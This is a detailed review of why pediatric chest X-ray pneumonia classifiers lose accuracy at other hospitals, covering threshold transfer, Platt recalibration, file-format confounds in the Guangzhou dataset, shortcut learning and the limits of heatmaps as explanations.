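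*Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a summary of the preprint by the medical imaging company PYCAD, describes how the threshold was chosen. Among the thresholds that caught at least 90% of the sick children in a set of Guangzhou tuning images, it was the one with the highest specificity. According to PYCAD, a looser threshold, also chosen only on Guangzhou images, served as a check.

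| | Guangzhou | Bangladesh | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.976 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Sensitivity at the main threshold | 95.1% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Sensitivity at the looser threshold | – | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Calculated sensitivity at 90% specificity | 94% | 46% | 36% |

The last row is a rough estimate, based on the AUCs, of how many sick children a classifier would find if its threshold were reset in each country to classify 90% of healthy children as healthy. The estimate relies on the same bell-curve assumption as the calculations for the confounded mixtures.

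In Bangladesh, the classifier still ranked a sick child above a healthy one in about four out of five pairs, but it missed 94% of the sick children. The weaker ranking alone would have lowered sensitivity from 94% to about 46%, a loss that changing the threshold cannot recover without lowering specificity. Sensitivity fell the rest of the way, to 6.2%, because the Guangzhou threshold was too strict for the Bangladeshi scores. According to PYCAD, the classifier correctly identified 99.9% of the healthy Bangladeshi children at that threshold, which is far stricter than anyone would choose for a disease that kills children.

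The threshold was also extreme, at 0.9999728 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 90% of the sick children in Guangzhou scored above it, but a sick child abroad who scored 0.999 would be classified as healthy. With the looser threshold, the network detected many more of the sick children in Bangladesh but only about one in six in Vietnam, so the extreme threshold was only part of the cause of the failure.

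These results contrast with those of Xin and colleagues, whose network classified every child from another hospital as sick. The difference in direction may not mean much, because a network's scores for unfamiliar images can shift up or down, and even images with fairly high scores are classified as healthy when the threshold is near 1.

The labels are also a less likely cause here, because a radiologist read each Vietnamese image directly and no software interpreted a report. The radiologist may still have used different criteria for pneumonia than the physicians in Guangzhou.

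Nazim-E-Alam tried variations of the classifier to test whether its design was at fault. A plain network that saw only the whole image fell from an AUC of 0.961 in Guangzhou to 0.749 in Bangladesh. A version with both views fell from 0.977 to 0.766, and one with added training against changes in image style fell from 0.966 to 0.789. All three lost about 0.2, so the more elaborate designs did not solve the problem. Because they share the same DenseNet-121 core, these results are weak evidence about very different architectures.

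### What 163 local labels restored

If a classifier still ranks patients fairly well at a new hospital, staff there can correct its scores with a small set of labelled local images. Nazim-E-Alam set aside 651 of the Bangladeshi images for this purpose and tested on the other 2,606. The smallest set used for correction had 163 labelled images, 5% of the collection.

The method, Platt recalibration, replaces every score s with

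1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

and chooses the two numbers a and b to fit the local labels. As long as a is positive, a higher score stays higher, so the AUC does not change. The network itself stays as it was.

Sensitivity on the remaining images rose from a few per cent to 88.3%, but specificity fell to 47.9%, and the classifier flagged 78.5% of all children. These three figures imply that about 73% of the children in this test had pneumonia and that 14.1 of every 100 children were healthy but flagged. PYCAD gives the same number of false alarms, so the figures are consistent.

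Under the same bell-curve assumption, a classifier with an AUC of 0.798 would have 89% sensitivity at 48% specificity, close to this classifier's 88%. Recalibration moved the classifier to another point on the same ROC curve. A threshold chosen to make sensitivity and specificity equal would have given about 72% for each.

Nearly three quarters of the children in the test have pneumonia, which makes the result look better than it would in a clinic. In the test, 82% of the children the classifier flags have the disease. In the Pakistani study of children with non-severe illness, 14% had pneumonia on the X-ray. At that rate, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 57 of every 100 children, and only 12 of those 57 would have pneumonia.

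Nazim-E-Alam repeated the 163-label fit 200 times. Sensitivity recovered similarly each time, but specificity varied a lot because, with 73% of the children sick, a sample of 163 holds only about 44 healthy ones. A specificity near 50%, measured on 44 children, has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. A hospital that wants to control its false alarms therefore needs more healthy children in its sample, even when sick children are plentiful.

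According to PYCAD, retraining the network's last block with 326 labels gave no better AUC than simple recalibration with the same labels. The loss in ranking performance is evidently harder to repair than the shift in scores.

Fixed thresholds can fail even for software that ranks children's X-rays very well. In *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, Shin, Han and colleagues tested commercial adult software on patients under 19, using the standard threshold of 15%. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review, reports AUCs of 0.973 to 0.996 for the four findings examined, but it also reports that the software found only half of the collapsed lungs in children aged two or younger. The team lowered the thresholds to 11% for collapsed lung, 14% for consolidation and 6%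 for fluid around the lung, but sensitivity for collapsed lung in the youngest children rose only from 0.5 to 0.6. These round figures suggest a handful of cases, so the improvement may be a single child.

Ranking measures alone would not have shown any of this. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), which compares ten classifiers on data from six countries, points out that a clinic uses a classifier at one threshold. It recommends fixing that threshold in advance and testing it on independent data.

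### A shift inside the Guangzhou dataset

Networks trained on the Guangzhou data have threshold problems even when tested on images from Guangzhou. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the official test folder resembles the training folder. They passed all the images through a ready-made ResNet-50 and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell which folder an image came from.

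The classifier distinguished images in the training folder from those in the test folder with an AUC of 0.697. The AUC was 0.898 for healthy children's images alone and 0.664 for pneumonia images alone. As a check, Vangala and colleagues split the training folder into two parts, keeping each patient's images together, and the classifier could hardly tell the parts apart (AUC 0.542). They found no near-copies of test images in the training folder, so near-copies do not explain the result. The healthy children in the test folder therefore differ systematically from those in the training folder, but the team could not say how without records of how the curators assembled the folders.

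They then trained eight pretrained networks, chose each one's threshold on held-out training images, and ran them on the test folder. Each network's AUC, averaged over three training runs, was between 0.893 and 0.974. (The paper gives the spread as 0.026, but its results differ by 0.081.) Sensitivity was between 96% and almost 100%, but specificity was only 56% to 67%. The network with the highest AUC, a vision transformer, classified 37% of the healthy children as having pneumonia.

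Choosing the threshold on the test images would have raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 0.787 to 0.870, but this can't be done legitimately in practice because it uses the test labels. A rule that needs no labels reached 0.863 by setting the threshold so that the share of children the network flags equals the share expected to have pneumonia. This rule works only if the expected share is known, and at a new hospital it often isn't.

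Recalibrating the scores with a single number fitted on held-out training images reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results only from 0.172 to 0.169, and the gap grew in 9 of 26 runs.

Vangala and colleagues gave a simple program only the properties of each X-ray's image file, not the image itself. These properties were the file's dimensions, size and JPEG compression settings, and whether it was colour or greyscale. The program told pneumonia from normal with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 on held-out files from the training folder, but 0.496 on the test folder, which is no better than guessing.

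So in the training folder, someone had stored or processed the images of sick and healthy children differently. File size can depend partly on anatomy, because detailed images compress less well than plain ones. But if the program had been detecting disease through file size, some of its success would have carried over to the test folder. Although all the Guangzhou images come from one hospital, a difference unrelated to disease separates the diagnoses almost perfectly in most of the dataset. The missing device records had left open whether such a difference existed.

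A file's properties are not part of a neural network's input, but they can leave traces in the pixels. Resizing images of different shapes to a square distorts chests by different amounts, shrinking blurs large images differently from small ones, and strong compression changes the fine texture. The experiments of Dack and Dai showed that networks are good at detecting such texture. Vangala and colleagues did not show that any pneumonia network relied on these traces.

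The file program fails on the test folder, but the networks still reached AUCs of up to 0.974 there, so they must also have learned something besides the traces that separates sick from healthy children. The same applies to the 0.95 that Xin and colleagues measured on that folder. A random split of the pooled images would not support this conclusion, because the file differences would then appear in both the training and test images.

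The low specificity is consistent with partial reliance on traces that processing left in the image files. A network that had learned to recognise healthy children partly by these traces would call many healthy children sick when the traces were missing, but would miss few sick children. All eight networks showed this pattern. A difference in age or illness between the two groups of healthy children could also produce it.

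### Guangzhou as a training set and as a test set

The child-only tests don't show whether Guangzhou is an unusually poor source of training data. Hossain and colleagues compared five datasets: Guangzhou, the PRF children from rural Bangladesh, and three adult datasets from the NIH, Stanford and Spain. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tested it on each of the others, giving twenty training-test pairs.

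Without adaptation, the average AUC over the twenty pairs was 0.830. The team then added unlabelled images from the test hospital to the training data and trained the network to favour features that do not reveal which hospital an image comes from. This raised the average to 0.866. The gain is an optimistic estimate, because for every adapted pair the team reported the highest AUC that the network reached on the test images at any point in training, and a hospital without labels could not identify that point.

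With adaptation, networks trained on Guangzhou images had the lowest average AUC on the other datasets, 0.816, while those trained on Stanford images had the highest, 0.893. Guangzhou was among the easiest test sets. The dataset of Bangladeshi children was the hardest, with an average AUC of 0.762 for networks trained on other datasets. That makes sense, because even its "normal" images come from children with suspected pneumonia.

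Hossain and colleagues link these results to how well a dataset's classes separate. Using features from a ready-made network, they measured whether each image was closer to images with the same diagnosis or to images with the other one. The separation score was 0.154 for Guangzhou and 0.009 for the Bangladeshi children. Across the five datasets, those with higher separation gave higher classifier scores when used for testing (a correlation of 0.934) and lower ones when used for training (−0.922). The team concludes that datasets with clearly separated classes are easy to test on and poor to train on.

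The half about training is weaker than it looks, because each network's average leaves out the dataset it was trained on. Even if the training set made no difference and every score depended only on the test set, the average for networks trained on Guangzhou would leave out the easy Guangzhou test and include the hard Bangladeshi one. The average for networks trained in Bangladesh would do the opposite. The easiest test set would then look like the worst training set, and the correlation would be exactly −0.934, which is the other correlation with its sign reversed. The measured correlation is almost the same, at −0.922.

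There is still some evidence that Guangzhou in particular is a worse training set. If scores depended only on the test set, every dataset would average at least about 0.84 as a training set. Guangzhou averaged 0.816, at least 0.02 lower. The shortfall may partly reflect the change of age group, since the Guangzhou images are of children and three of the four other datasets contain adults.

Another observation from the study suggests a reason. Networks trained on the two most separable collections, Guangzhou and the NIH adults, reached 90% to 95% accuracy on their training images almost at once and then improved little. Hossain and colleagues think that such networks need only a few narrow features peculiar to the dataset. They present this explanation as consistent with their results, not as proven. File traces like those Vangala and colleagues found would be natural candidates for such features.

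### Reports of success on other children

Some papers seem to show child-trained classifiers doing well in several countries. In most of them, the network did not move.

Liz, Tagarro and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Network Models for Pediatric Pneumonia Diagnosis*, used 950 X-rays of Israeli children aged one month to 16 years. All the children had signs of pneumonia, and the task was to tell consolidation from other infiltrates. Groups of five small networks had an average AUC of 0.89. To confirm that the approach was robust, the team then trained five new networks on the Guangzhou training images and reported an AUC of 0.976 for telling pneumonia from normal lungs. This shows that the same method works on two datasets, but it does not test whether a network trained on one works on the other.

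Raghaw, Bhore and colleagues (2024), in *An Explainable Contrastive-based Dilated Convolutional Network with Transformer for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection*, present results on four datasets as evidence of generalisation. Their network, XCCNet, was 99.76% accurate on the Guangzhou data, 91.56% on the Vietnam data and 92.87% on the NIH children. They split each dataset randomly into 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, so all of these tests are internal.

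Another probable flaw is that the test sets included artificial X-rays, which the team generated to balance the classes. For Vietnam, they added 4,860 artificial pneumonia images to 1,110 real ones. The printed accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 48% of the Vietnamese test images showed pneumonia. The share is 15.5% among the real images and 50% with the artificial ones included, so the test set evidently contained artificial images, all of them showing pneumonia. This is a new batch effect, caused by the image generator. A program that labelled the generator's images as pneumonia and all others as healthy would have been right on about 91% of such a collection, close to XCCNet's 91.56%. XCCNet did not do exactly this, because it also raised some false alarms, but its score cannot show how well it detects pneumonia in real Vietnamese children.

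The NIH results also have a labeling problem. The paper's text gives 278 children with pneumonia and 147 without, but its table of datasets reverses these numbers. The table is probably right, since Xin and colleagues found 276 normal images. Both teams seem to have started from the same 425 images of children aged one to five, because the odd percentages in the earlier paper match a total of 425. Xin and colleagues left out 42 images with other findings, while Raghaw and colleagues apparently kept nearly all of them and counted them as pneumonia.

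*Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* (2026) describes a network trained on 5,216 Guangzhou images and tested on 3,050 images from another public collection. That collection contains only PA images, which are rare in small children, so the patients are probably older. It also has exactly 1,525 images of each class, which suggests that someone compiled it for classification. If the compilers took the two classes from different sources, the test would be confounded.

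### Adult-trained networks on children

Some tests in the opposite direction were truly external. The Maryland team's adult-trained network, from the open-source library TorchXRayVision, detected pneumonia in 80% of the sick children in Guangzhou. Training on adults is very unlikely to have taught it which file settings went with pneumonia in Guangzhou, so its success must rest largely on signs in the image that children and adults share.

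Morton reports that the network did worse on viral pneumonia, but both groups in this comparison include all 1,583 healthy children. The "bacterial" group's 4,363 images, for example, are the 2,780 bacterial cases plus the healthy children. With the healthy children removed, the network found 2,222 of 2,780 bacterial cases and 1,189 of 1,493 viral ones, or 80% of each. It appeared to do worse on viral pneumonia because the same healthy children were mixed into a smaller group of sick ones.

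However, Guangzhou was one of the two easiest test sets for Hossain and colleagues, so a passable result there is a modest achievement. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.82 on the Guangzhou children, hardly more than the 0.798 that a Guangzhou-trained network reached in Bangladesh on a test that was probably harder.

Consecutive routine X-rays are a better test because they keep the mix of illnesses that a hospital sees. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial tool for adults, on 958 consecutive X-rays of children aged 2 to 14. A radiologist reread each image, compared the result with the original report, and settled disagreements in a joint reading. The study involved staff from Lunit, the tool's maker, and left out children under two, who are the hardest patients for adult tools.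 In one study covered by *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, 81.5% of the wrong results came from children aged two or younger. Good results on older children therefore don't show that a tool works for the youngest, the age group in which pneumonia kills most.

### What a shortcut explains in each failure

A simple source shortcut shifts all the scores at a new hospital in roughly the same way, so it can make a threshold flag everyone or no one, but it cannot by itself explain a lower AUC.

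A shortcut can reduce the AUC indirectly. A network that relied mostly on file traces during training may have learned less about consolidation, as seems to have happened with the totally confounded mixtures. The cue may also vary within the new hospital for reasons unrelated to disease, as framing does in the NIH images, which adds noise to the ranking. But harder cases, different labels and unfamiliar anatomy also lower the AUC, and every external test on children changed several of these at once.

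The fall to 6.2% sensitivity in Bangladesh came partly from a shift in scores, which 163 labels largely corrected, and partly from worse ranking, which they did not improve. In Vietnam, the ranking was a little worse than in Bangladesh and the scores had shifted further. Both problems were largest in the NIH children, but the labels there are too poor to tell how much ranking was really lost. In the Guangzhou test folder, the networks kept most of their ranking ability but lost much of their specificity. The hospital and age range there are the same as in training, but a difference in image files that tracks the diagnosis in the training data is known to be absent. A shortcut is therefore a more plausible explanation for this failure than for the others.

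According to PYCAD, images from Bangladesh that showed only the background still gave an AUC of 0.719, so something outside the lungs must be associated with pneumonia in both countries. This cue is not specific to one source and might be the way staff position very sick children. A classifier that used it would appear better at detecting pneumonia on an external test than it really is.

A more direct test for shortcuts would be to save all the Guangzhou training images in one format, size and compression, then train a network on sick and healthy children whose original files had similar properties. If the network's AUC in Bangladesh stayed the same or rose, and its scores moved less, the file traces would be a large part of the problem. If it failed just as badly, the cause would lie in the children, the X-ray machines or the labels.

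## Whether the classifiers use anatomy and body position

Maleki and colleagues reported that their network classified nearly every healthy child as sick. They drew a heatmap for one of these children and concluded that the network made this error because it relied on anatomic structures and body position instead of the appearance of the lungs. If they are right, developers could avoid the error by matching sick and healthy patients for age and posture. If the network instead relied on the grain or contrast of the Guangzhou images, matching the patients would not help as long as the two groups came from different hospitals.

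### How researchers make a heatmap

Class activation mapping relies on how networks such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 compute their output. The last convolutional layer reduces an X-ray to a coarse grid and gives the strength of each feature in each cell. For an image of 320 by 320 pixels, DenseNet-121 produces a grid of 10 by 10 cells with 1,024 features per cell. The network averages each feature over the grid, multiplies each average by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant, the bias. It then converts the resulting score into a probability.

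To draw the map, researchers skip the averaging. In each cell they multiply every feature by its weight and add up the products:

M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u, v)

Here Aₖ(u, v) is the strength of feature k in the cell at row u and column v, and wₖ is that feature's weight for pneumonia. They then stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray and colour it. Suppose a grid has only four cells, with values 6, 2, −1 and 1. Their average is 2, and adding a bias of −1 gives a score of 1, or a probability of 73%. The first cell would be the brightest on the map.

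The average of the map, plus the bias, always equals the score. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* points out that the map is not independent evidence about the decision, because it only spreads the same score over the image. Grad-CAM, which also works for other network designs, gives the same map for these networks, with negative values set to zero.

Integrated gradients assigns a value to every pixel. A gradient measures how much the score changes when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. The gradient at the finished image can mislead. Imagine a score that equals the brightness of a single pixel up to 1 and then stays at 1. If the pixel's brightness is 2, making it slightly brighter changes nothing and the gradient is zero, although this pixel produced the whole score. The method avoids this by starting from a reference image and blending it step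 by step into the X-ray:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In this formula, x is the X-ray, x′ the reference image, i a pixel, f the network's score, and α the position along the path, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the X-ray. In practice, a program computes the gradients at blends of the two images, averages them, and multiplies the result by the difference in brightness between the X-ray and the reference. In the example, with a reference brightness of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the brightness difference of 2 gives 1, the correct share. The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the scores for the X-ray and the reference.

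### The map of one healthy child

Maleki and colleagues used integrated gradients to mark in red the pixels that contributed most to a "pneumonia" prediction. Their interpretation is plausible, since a small child's chest differs from an adult's in many visible ways, but the marked image adds little support for it.

A healthy child's X-ray has no pneumonia for a heat map to highlight, so the map must highlight healthy lungs or something else, whatever led the network to its answer. A well-trained network that gave an occasional false positive would produce a similar map.

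The choice of reference also affects the result. A pixel that is equally bright in the X-ray and the reference gets a value of zero. Air-filled lungs are among the darkest parts of a chest X-ray, so a black reference gives them little colour even when the network responds strongly to them. The paper's main text does not name the reference. The X-ray of a healthy adult would have been a better choice than a black image, because the values would then add up to the difference in score between that adult and this child, which is what needs explaining.

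Even a perfect map shows only where the evidence is. The pixels of a shoulder show its position, but they also reflect the image's exposure and contain traces of its compression. Dack and Dai's networks could recognise an X-ray's source from texture without anatomy and from outlines without texture. Maleki and colleagues' network very probably had access to both kinds of cue, which occupy the same pixels. Maleki and colleagues also published no map of a sick child or a healthy adult for comparison, nor any from a network trained without the confounding.

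### Maps from Guangzhou and from the NIH

Xin and colleagues published seven class activation maps from the network whose performance fell sharply on American children. Four are of Guangzhou children with pneumonia. The two bacterial cases have highlights on the consolidation, and the two viral cases have them on thickened tissue near the lung roots and around the airways. The other three maps are of NIH children and highlight the skull, the upper central chest or the abdomen.

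Because ResNet-50 averages over its grid, the coloured cells raised the score. This is consistent with the network placing every NIH child above the threshold, and it supports the idea that body parts rarely seen in training pushed the scores up. It does not show that the network mistook bone for consolidation. Xin and colleagues caution that the maps don't show what made those areas important. A cell over the skull also contains information from its surroundings, and the published maps cover three of the 383 NIH images. A count of the images whose strongest cell lay outside the chest would have been more informative.

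The Guangzhou maps are less reassuring than they look, because the file differences that Vangala and colleagues found between sick and healthy children can leave traces in the lungs as well as the margins. A network could rely on those traces and still produce a map centred on the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a similar case, in which heatmaps from Bassi and Attux's classifier covered areas that radiologists had marked as potentially important for COVID-19, yet their experiments also revealed a bias in the dataset.

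### How often heatmaps point to the disease

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors* (2026) tested heatmaps on a much larger scale. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH images and examined 303,768 decisions by each model, on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Radiologists had outlined the abnormal area for 520 findings in the Stanford images. Other radiologists had marked the point they thought most representative of each finding, and 88.8% of these points fell inside the outline. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer.

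The rate depended heavily on the finding. With DenseNet-121, the map's peak landed on 96.4% of the enlarged hearts at the NIH, but on only 5.3% of the cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is big and always in about the same place, so a map can hit it without much precision. The exact percentages may not apply to children with pneumonia, because the Hanoi patients were all adults and the 520 findings do not include pneumonia, which the Stanford collection does not outline.

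A heatmap that misses the finding is only weak evidence that a network relies on a shortcut. DenseNet-121 ranked patients well at all three sites, but its heatmaps missed 42.5% of the outlined findings. Even if networks that rely on a shortcut always missed, and other networks missed as often as DenseNet-121, a single miss would multiply the odds that a given network relies on a shortcut by only 1/0.425, or about 2.4. Several heatmaps from the same network would not add much more evidence, since their errors tend to occur together.

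Maps concentrated outside the chest are rarer. The researchers divided the share of colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest filled, so an evenly coloured map would score 1. Fewer than 3% of the maps for DenseNet-121's positive predictions scored below 1. Xin and colleagues' maps, which highlighted the skull and abdomen, are therefore unusual for a convolutional network and suggest that something had gone wrong, as the AUC of 0.54 had already shown.

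According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Sex disparities in pneumonia AI*, 64.7% of a pneumonia classifier's Grad-CAM colour lay within the lungs in images of men, compared with 60.8% in images of women. The researchers suggested that soft tissue or the image border might have influenced the network, but stressed that they had not tested this. An evenly coloured map would also produce such a gap if women's lungs filled a slightly smaller part of the frame, so the comparison needs a correction for lung area.

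In the 2026 study, heatmaps failed as a safeguard. Developers often offer them on the assumption that a doctor will notice when the colour is in the wrong place, but DenseNet-121's maps were about equally concentrated on the chest when a positive answer was right and when it was wrong. At the NIH, this concentration separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.484, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold, had an AUC of 0.646.

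Adding the maps to a confidence-based check never improved its AUC by more than 0.011, and for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi it lowered the AUC by 0.023. At the NIH, answers with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, and the check had learned to rate them as less reliable. In Hanoi, such answers were right more often. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive answers there would have cut the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the most concentrated maps.

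The likely explanation is that a false alarm arises when the network finds strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest whether or not the patient is sick. The maps reflected what the network had computed, since they changed completely when the researchers replaced the trained final layer with random values, but they did not show whether the computation was right.

These results are about using heatmaps to catch individual errors made by networks trained on sick and healthy patients from one hospital. Heatmaps might expose shortcuts more clearly in a network whose training data were totally confounded, but nobody has run the same large comparison on such a network.

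### Changing the X-ray and measuring the answer

A more direct way to test whether a feature matters is to change it and see whether the score changes. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did this for COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

Many developers of COVID-19 classifiers had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this design in their first dataset, which combined 112,120 NIH images with 408 images that volunteers had gathered online, largely from the figures of scientific papers. Their second dataset, meant to be fairer, combined 1,596 COVID-19 images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 images from PadChest, which comes from one hospital in the same region. The COVID-19 images and the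 others still came from entirely separate sources, however, and the PadChest images date from before the pandemic.

The team trained a DenseNet-121 network on each dataset and tested both networks on both datasets. The first network's AUC fell from 0.992 on its own dataset to 0.76 on the other, and the second's fell from 0.995 to 0.70. Both lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team trained hundreds of networks, because published papers describe how to train a network but don't supply the trained one, and training results vary by chance.

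DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether network size or differences in labeling explained the drop in performance. Large networks might be especially prone to learning shortcuts, but a smaller network and a simple linear classifier did no better on the other dataset. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal X-rays, but performance still dropped when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

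They then drew heatmaps with expected gradients, a method that averages integrated gradients over many reference images, in this case training images without COVID-19. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on published figures, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

So far the evidence, a drop in performance and some suspicious pictures, resembles that of Maleki and colleagues. But DeGrave and colleagues also edited the X-rays. They swapped the side markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. In another image without COVID-19, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the COVID-19 images. The table converts the network's output from log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds of COVID-19) into probabilities.

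| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 image gets the other image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Image without COVID-19 gets the COVID-19 image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 1 in a million | 49.8% |
| Image without COVID-19 has its shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 | 1 in 119 |

The new marker changed the network's prediction for one healthy-looking X-ray from a near-certain negative to about even odds of COVID-19. Moving the shoulders multiplied the predicted odds by more than 600, but the network would still have classified the image as negative. The COVID-19 image stayed firmly positive without its marker, so the network must have based that prediction on other features.

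Any clumsy edit might change a network's output, so the team compared the edit in each row with 1,000 edits that used randomly chosen patches of the same size. Judging by their P values, none of the random patches lowered the COVID-19 image's score as much as the marker swap did. In each of the other two rows, four of the 1,000 random patches raised the score more than the deliberate edit. For the shoulders, the random patches went into the same top corners, so covering up what was there before cannot alone explain the effect.

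The shoulder experiment is the most direct evidence in this literature that body position can change a chest X-ray classifier's output. However, its figures describe individual images and concern adults with COVID-19, and the marker had a far larger effect.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of image generators to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble X-rays with it, and the reverse. The generators changed the whiteness of the lungs, and often the side markers and the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This confirms that the generators changed something the classifiers used, but not which change mattered, because they changed many things at once.

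### Cues that survive the move to another hospital

Like chest tubes, a patient's sex and the projection of the image are visible in X-rays from every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise sex and projection, and these networks had AUCs of at least 0.949 on both datasets. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use these cues at a new hospital.

A network that relied on projection would benefit from it on the other dataset only if projection were linked to COVID-19 in the same direction there. In the second dataset, 58.1% of the images from the COVID-19 collection were AP, against 4.7% of those from PadChest. The relation was reversed in the first dataset, where 26% of the images gathered online were AP, against 40% of the NIH images. The formula for the AUC of a source works for any yes-or-no cue. For AP projection as a sign of COVID-19, it gives about 0.77 in the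 second dataset but 0.43, worse than guessing, in the first. A network that had learned to link AP images with COVID-19 would therefore have lost accuracy on the first dataset. Projection may explain part of the drop in performance, but it cannot have raised the external scores.

Shoulder position is a better candidate, since the shoulders lay higher in the COVID-19 images of both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Their data support a loss of about half of the networks' performance. They did not measure how much of the remaining half came from cues such as posture, so that share is an inference.

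Hiding parts of an X-ray gives a rough measurement of this kind for children. According to PYCAD's summary, Nazim-E-Alam's classifier reached an AUC of 0.719 in Bangladesh using only the background, presumably everything outside the lungs, and 0.667 using only the border. The preprint's abstract lists shortcut signals among the things tested but gives neither figure.

On whole images, the AUC was 0.798. If the lungs and the background carried independent information, the classifier combined the two perfectly, and the scores followed normal distributions, the lungs alone would have needed an AUC of only about 0.73 to produce that result, hardly more than the background. These assumptions are generous, but the calculation shows how much of a respectable external score might come from outside the lungs.

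Even when the lung is hidden, the edge of the mask shows its size and shape, which can change with disease and with how deeply a child breathes in. If a program draws the mask, it may treat a dense white patch beside the heart as part of the heart, which leaves some of the pneumonia in the "background". The network was also not trained on masked images, so its scores for them may reflect the unfamiliar look of the mask as well as the anatomy. These objections apply less to the AUC of 0.667 from the border, since little of the lung lies near the edge of the frame. The border does contain the arms, shoulders, abdomen and markers.

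The masked images show what the network can do with only the background, but not that it used the background when the lungs were visible. To test that, Nazim-E-Alam would have to keep each child's lungs and swap the background with another child's, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

Hospitals would prefer to know about such cues before they collect their own images. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a method for estimating, without external data, how well a model will perform elsewhere. An estimate made only from a developer's own images can correct for a cue that varies within them, such as texture, but not for the effect of something they lack. The Guangzhou images rarely include the skull, so no test on them could have revealed how Xin and colleagues' network would respond to one.

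### Anatomy, posture or texture

The evidence for a shortcut in Maleki and colleagues' network comes from the separate test on healthy children and the balanced control that Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues trained. Together, these show that the link between source and diagnosis caused the shortcut, which no heatmap could show, but they cannot show which difference between the sources mattered.

Once a test has shown that some shortcut exists, a heatmap can suggest where to look for it, and it is useful even if it is wrong four times in ten. Editing that part of the image can then confirm or reject the suggestion, with random edits as a control. DeGrave and colleagues did this for the side markers. Swapping the markers had more effect than the random patches. If the heatmaps had been misleading, the effects would have been similar.

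Nobody has published a test that edits X-rays one feature at a time to see what changes the predictions of networks trained on sick children and healthy adults. Researchers could easily enlarge a healthy child's chest to adult proportions, move the arms and shoulders, or match the contrast and fine grain of the RSNA images without changing the anatomy, then record which edit changed the prediction from "pneumonia" to "normal".

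Texture may matter more than Maleki and colleagues supposed, because it covers the entire image and is the kind of easily extracted cue that Hermann and colleagues found networks favour. But anatomy could easily have been the stronger cue here, because the difference in anatomy between a three-year-old and an adult is much larger than any difference between the adult collections that Dack and Dai compared. The evidence that the classifiers use body position is one heatmap of one child and an analogy with the shoulders of adult COVID-19 patients.

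## How often published studies contain the fault

Maleki and colleagues deliberately combined sick children with healthy adults to show what goes wrong. In 2020, many researchers accidentally did almost the same thing with the ages reversed, combining COVID-19 patients who were mostly adults with the Guangzhou children, who served as the people without COVID-19.

### COVID-19 classifiers in the first year of the pandemic

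Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, searched for every paper and preprint from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a new machine-learning model for COVID-19 based on chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers and removed duplicates and off-topic papers, which left 319. They then kept the 61 (62 in the 2021 journal version) that explained their methods well enough for someone else to repeat the work. They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

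Sixteen of the 61 papers used the Guangzhou children as a control group, and most of those 16 did not mention that the patients were between one and five years old. Many of the 61 papers dealt with CT scans, for which the children's X-rays could not serve as controls, and only 22 diagnosed COVID-19 from X-rays. If all 16 are among those 22, as seems likely, nearly three quarters of the X-ray papers used children as controls.

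Roberts and colleagues expect a model trained this way to score too well because it only tells children from adults. That fits what Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found when they trained networks on sick adults and healthy children. But most of the COVID-19 papers had three classes: COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. Age could separate COVID-19 from the other two classes, but those could both come from Guangzhou, so the network needed another cue to tell them apart. A high three-class score may therefore partly reflect real signs of pneumonia.

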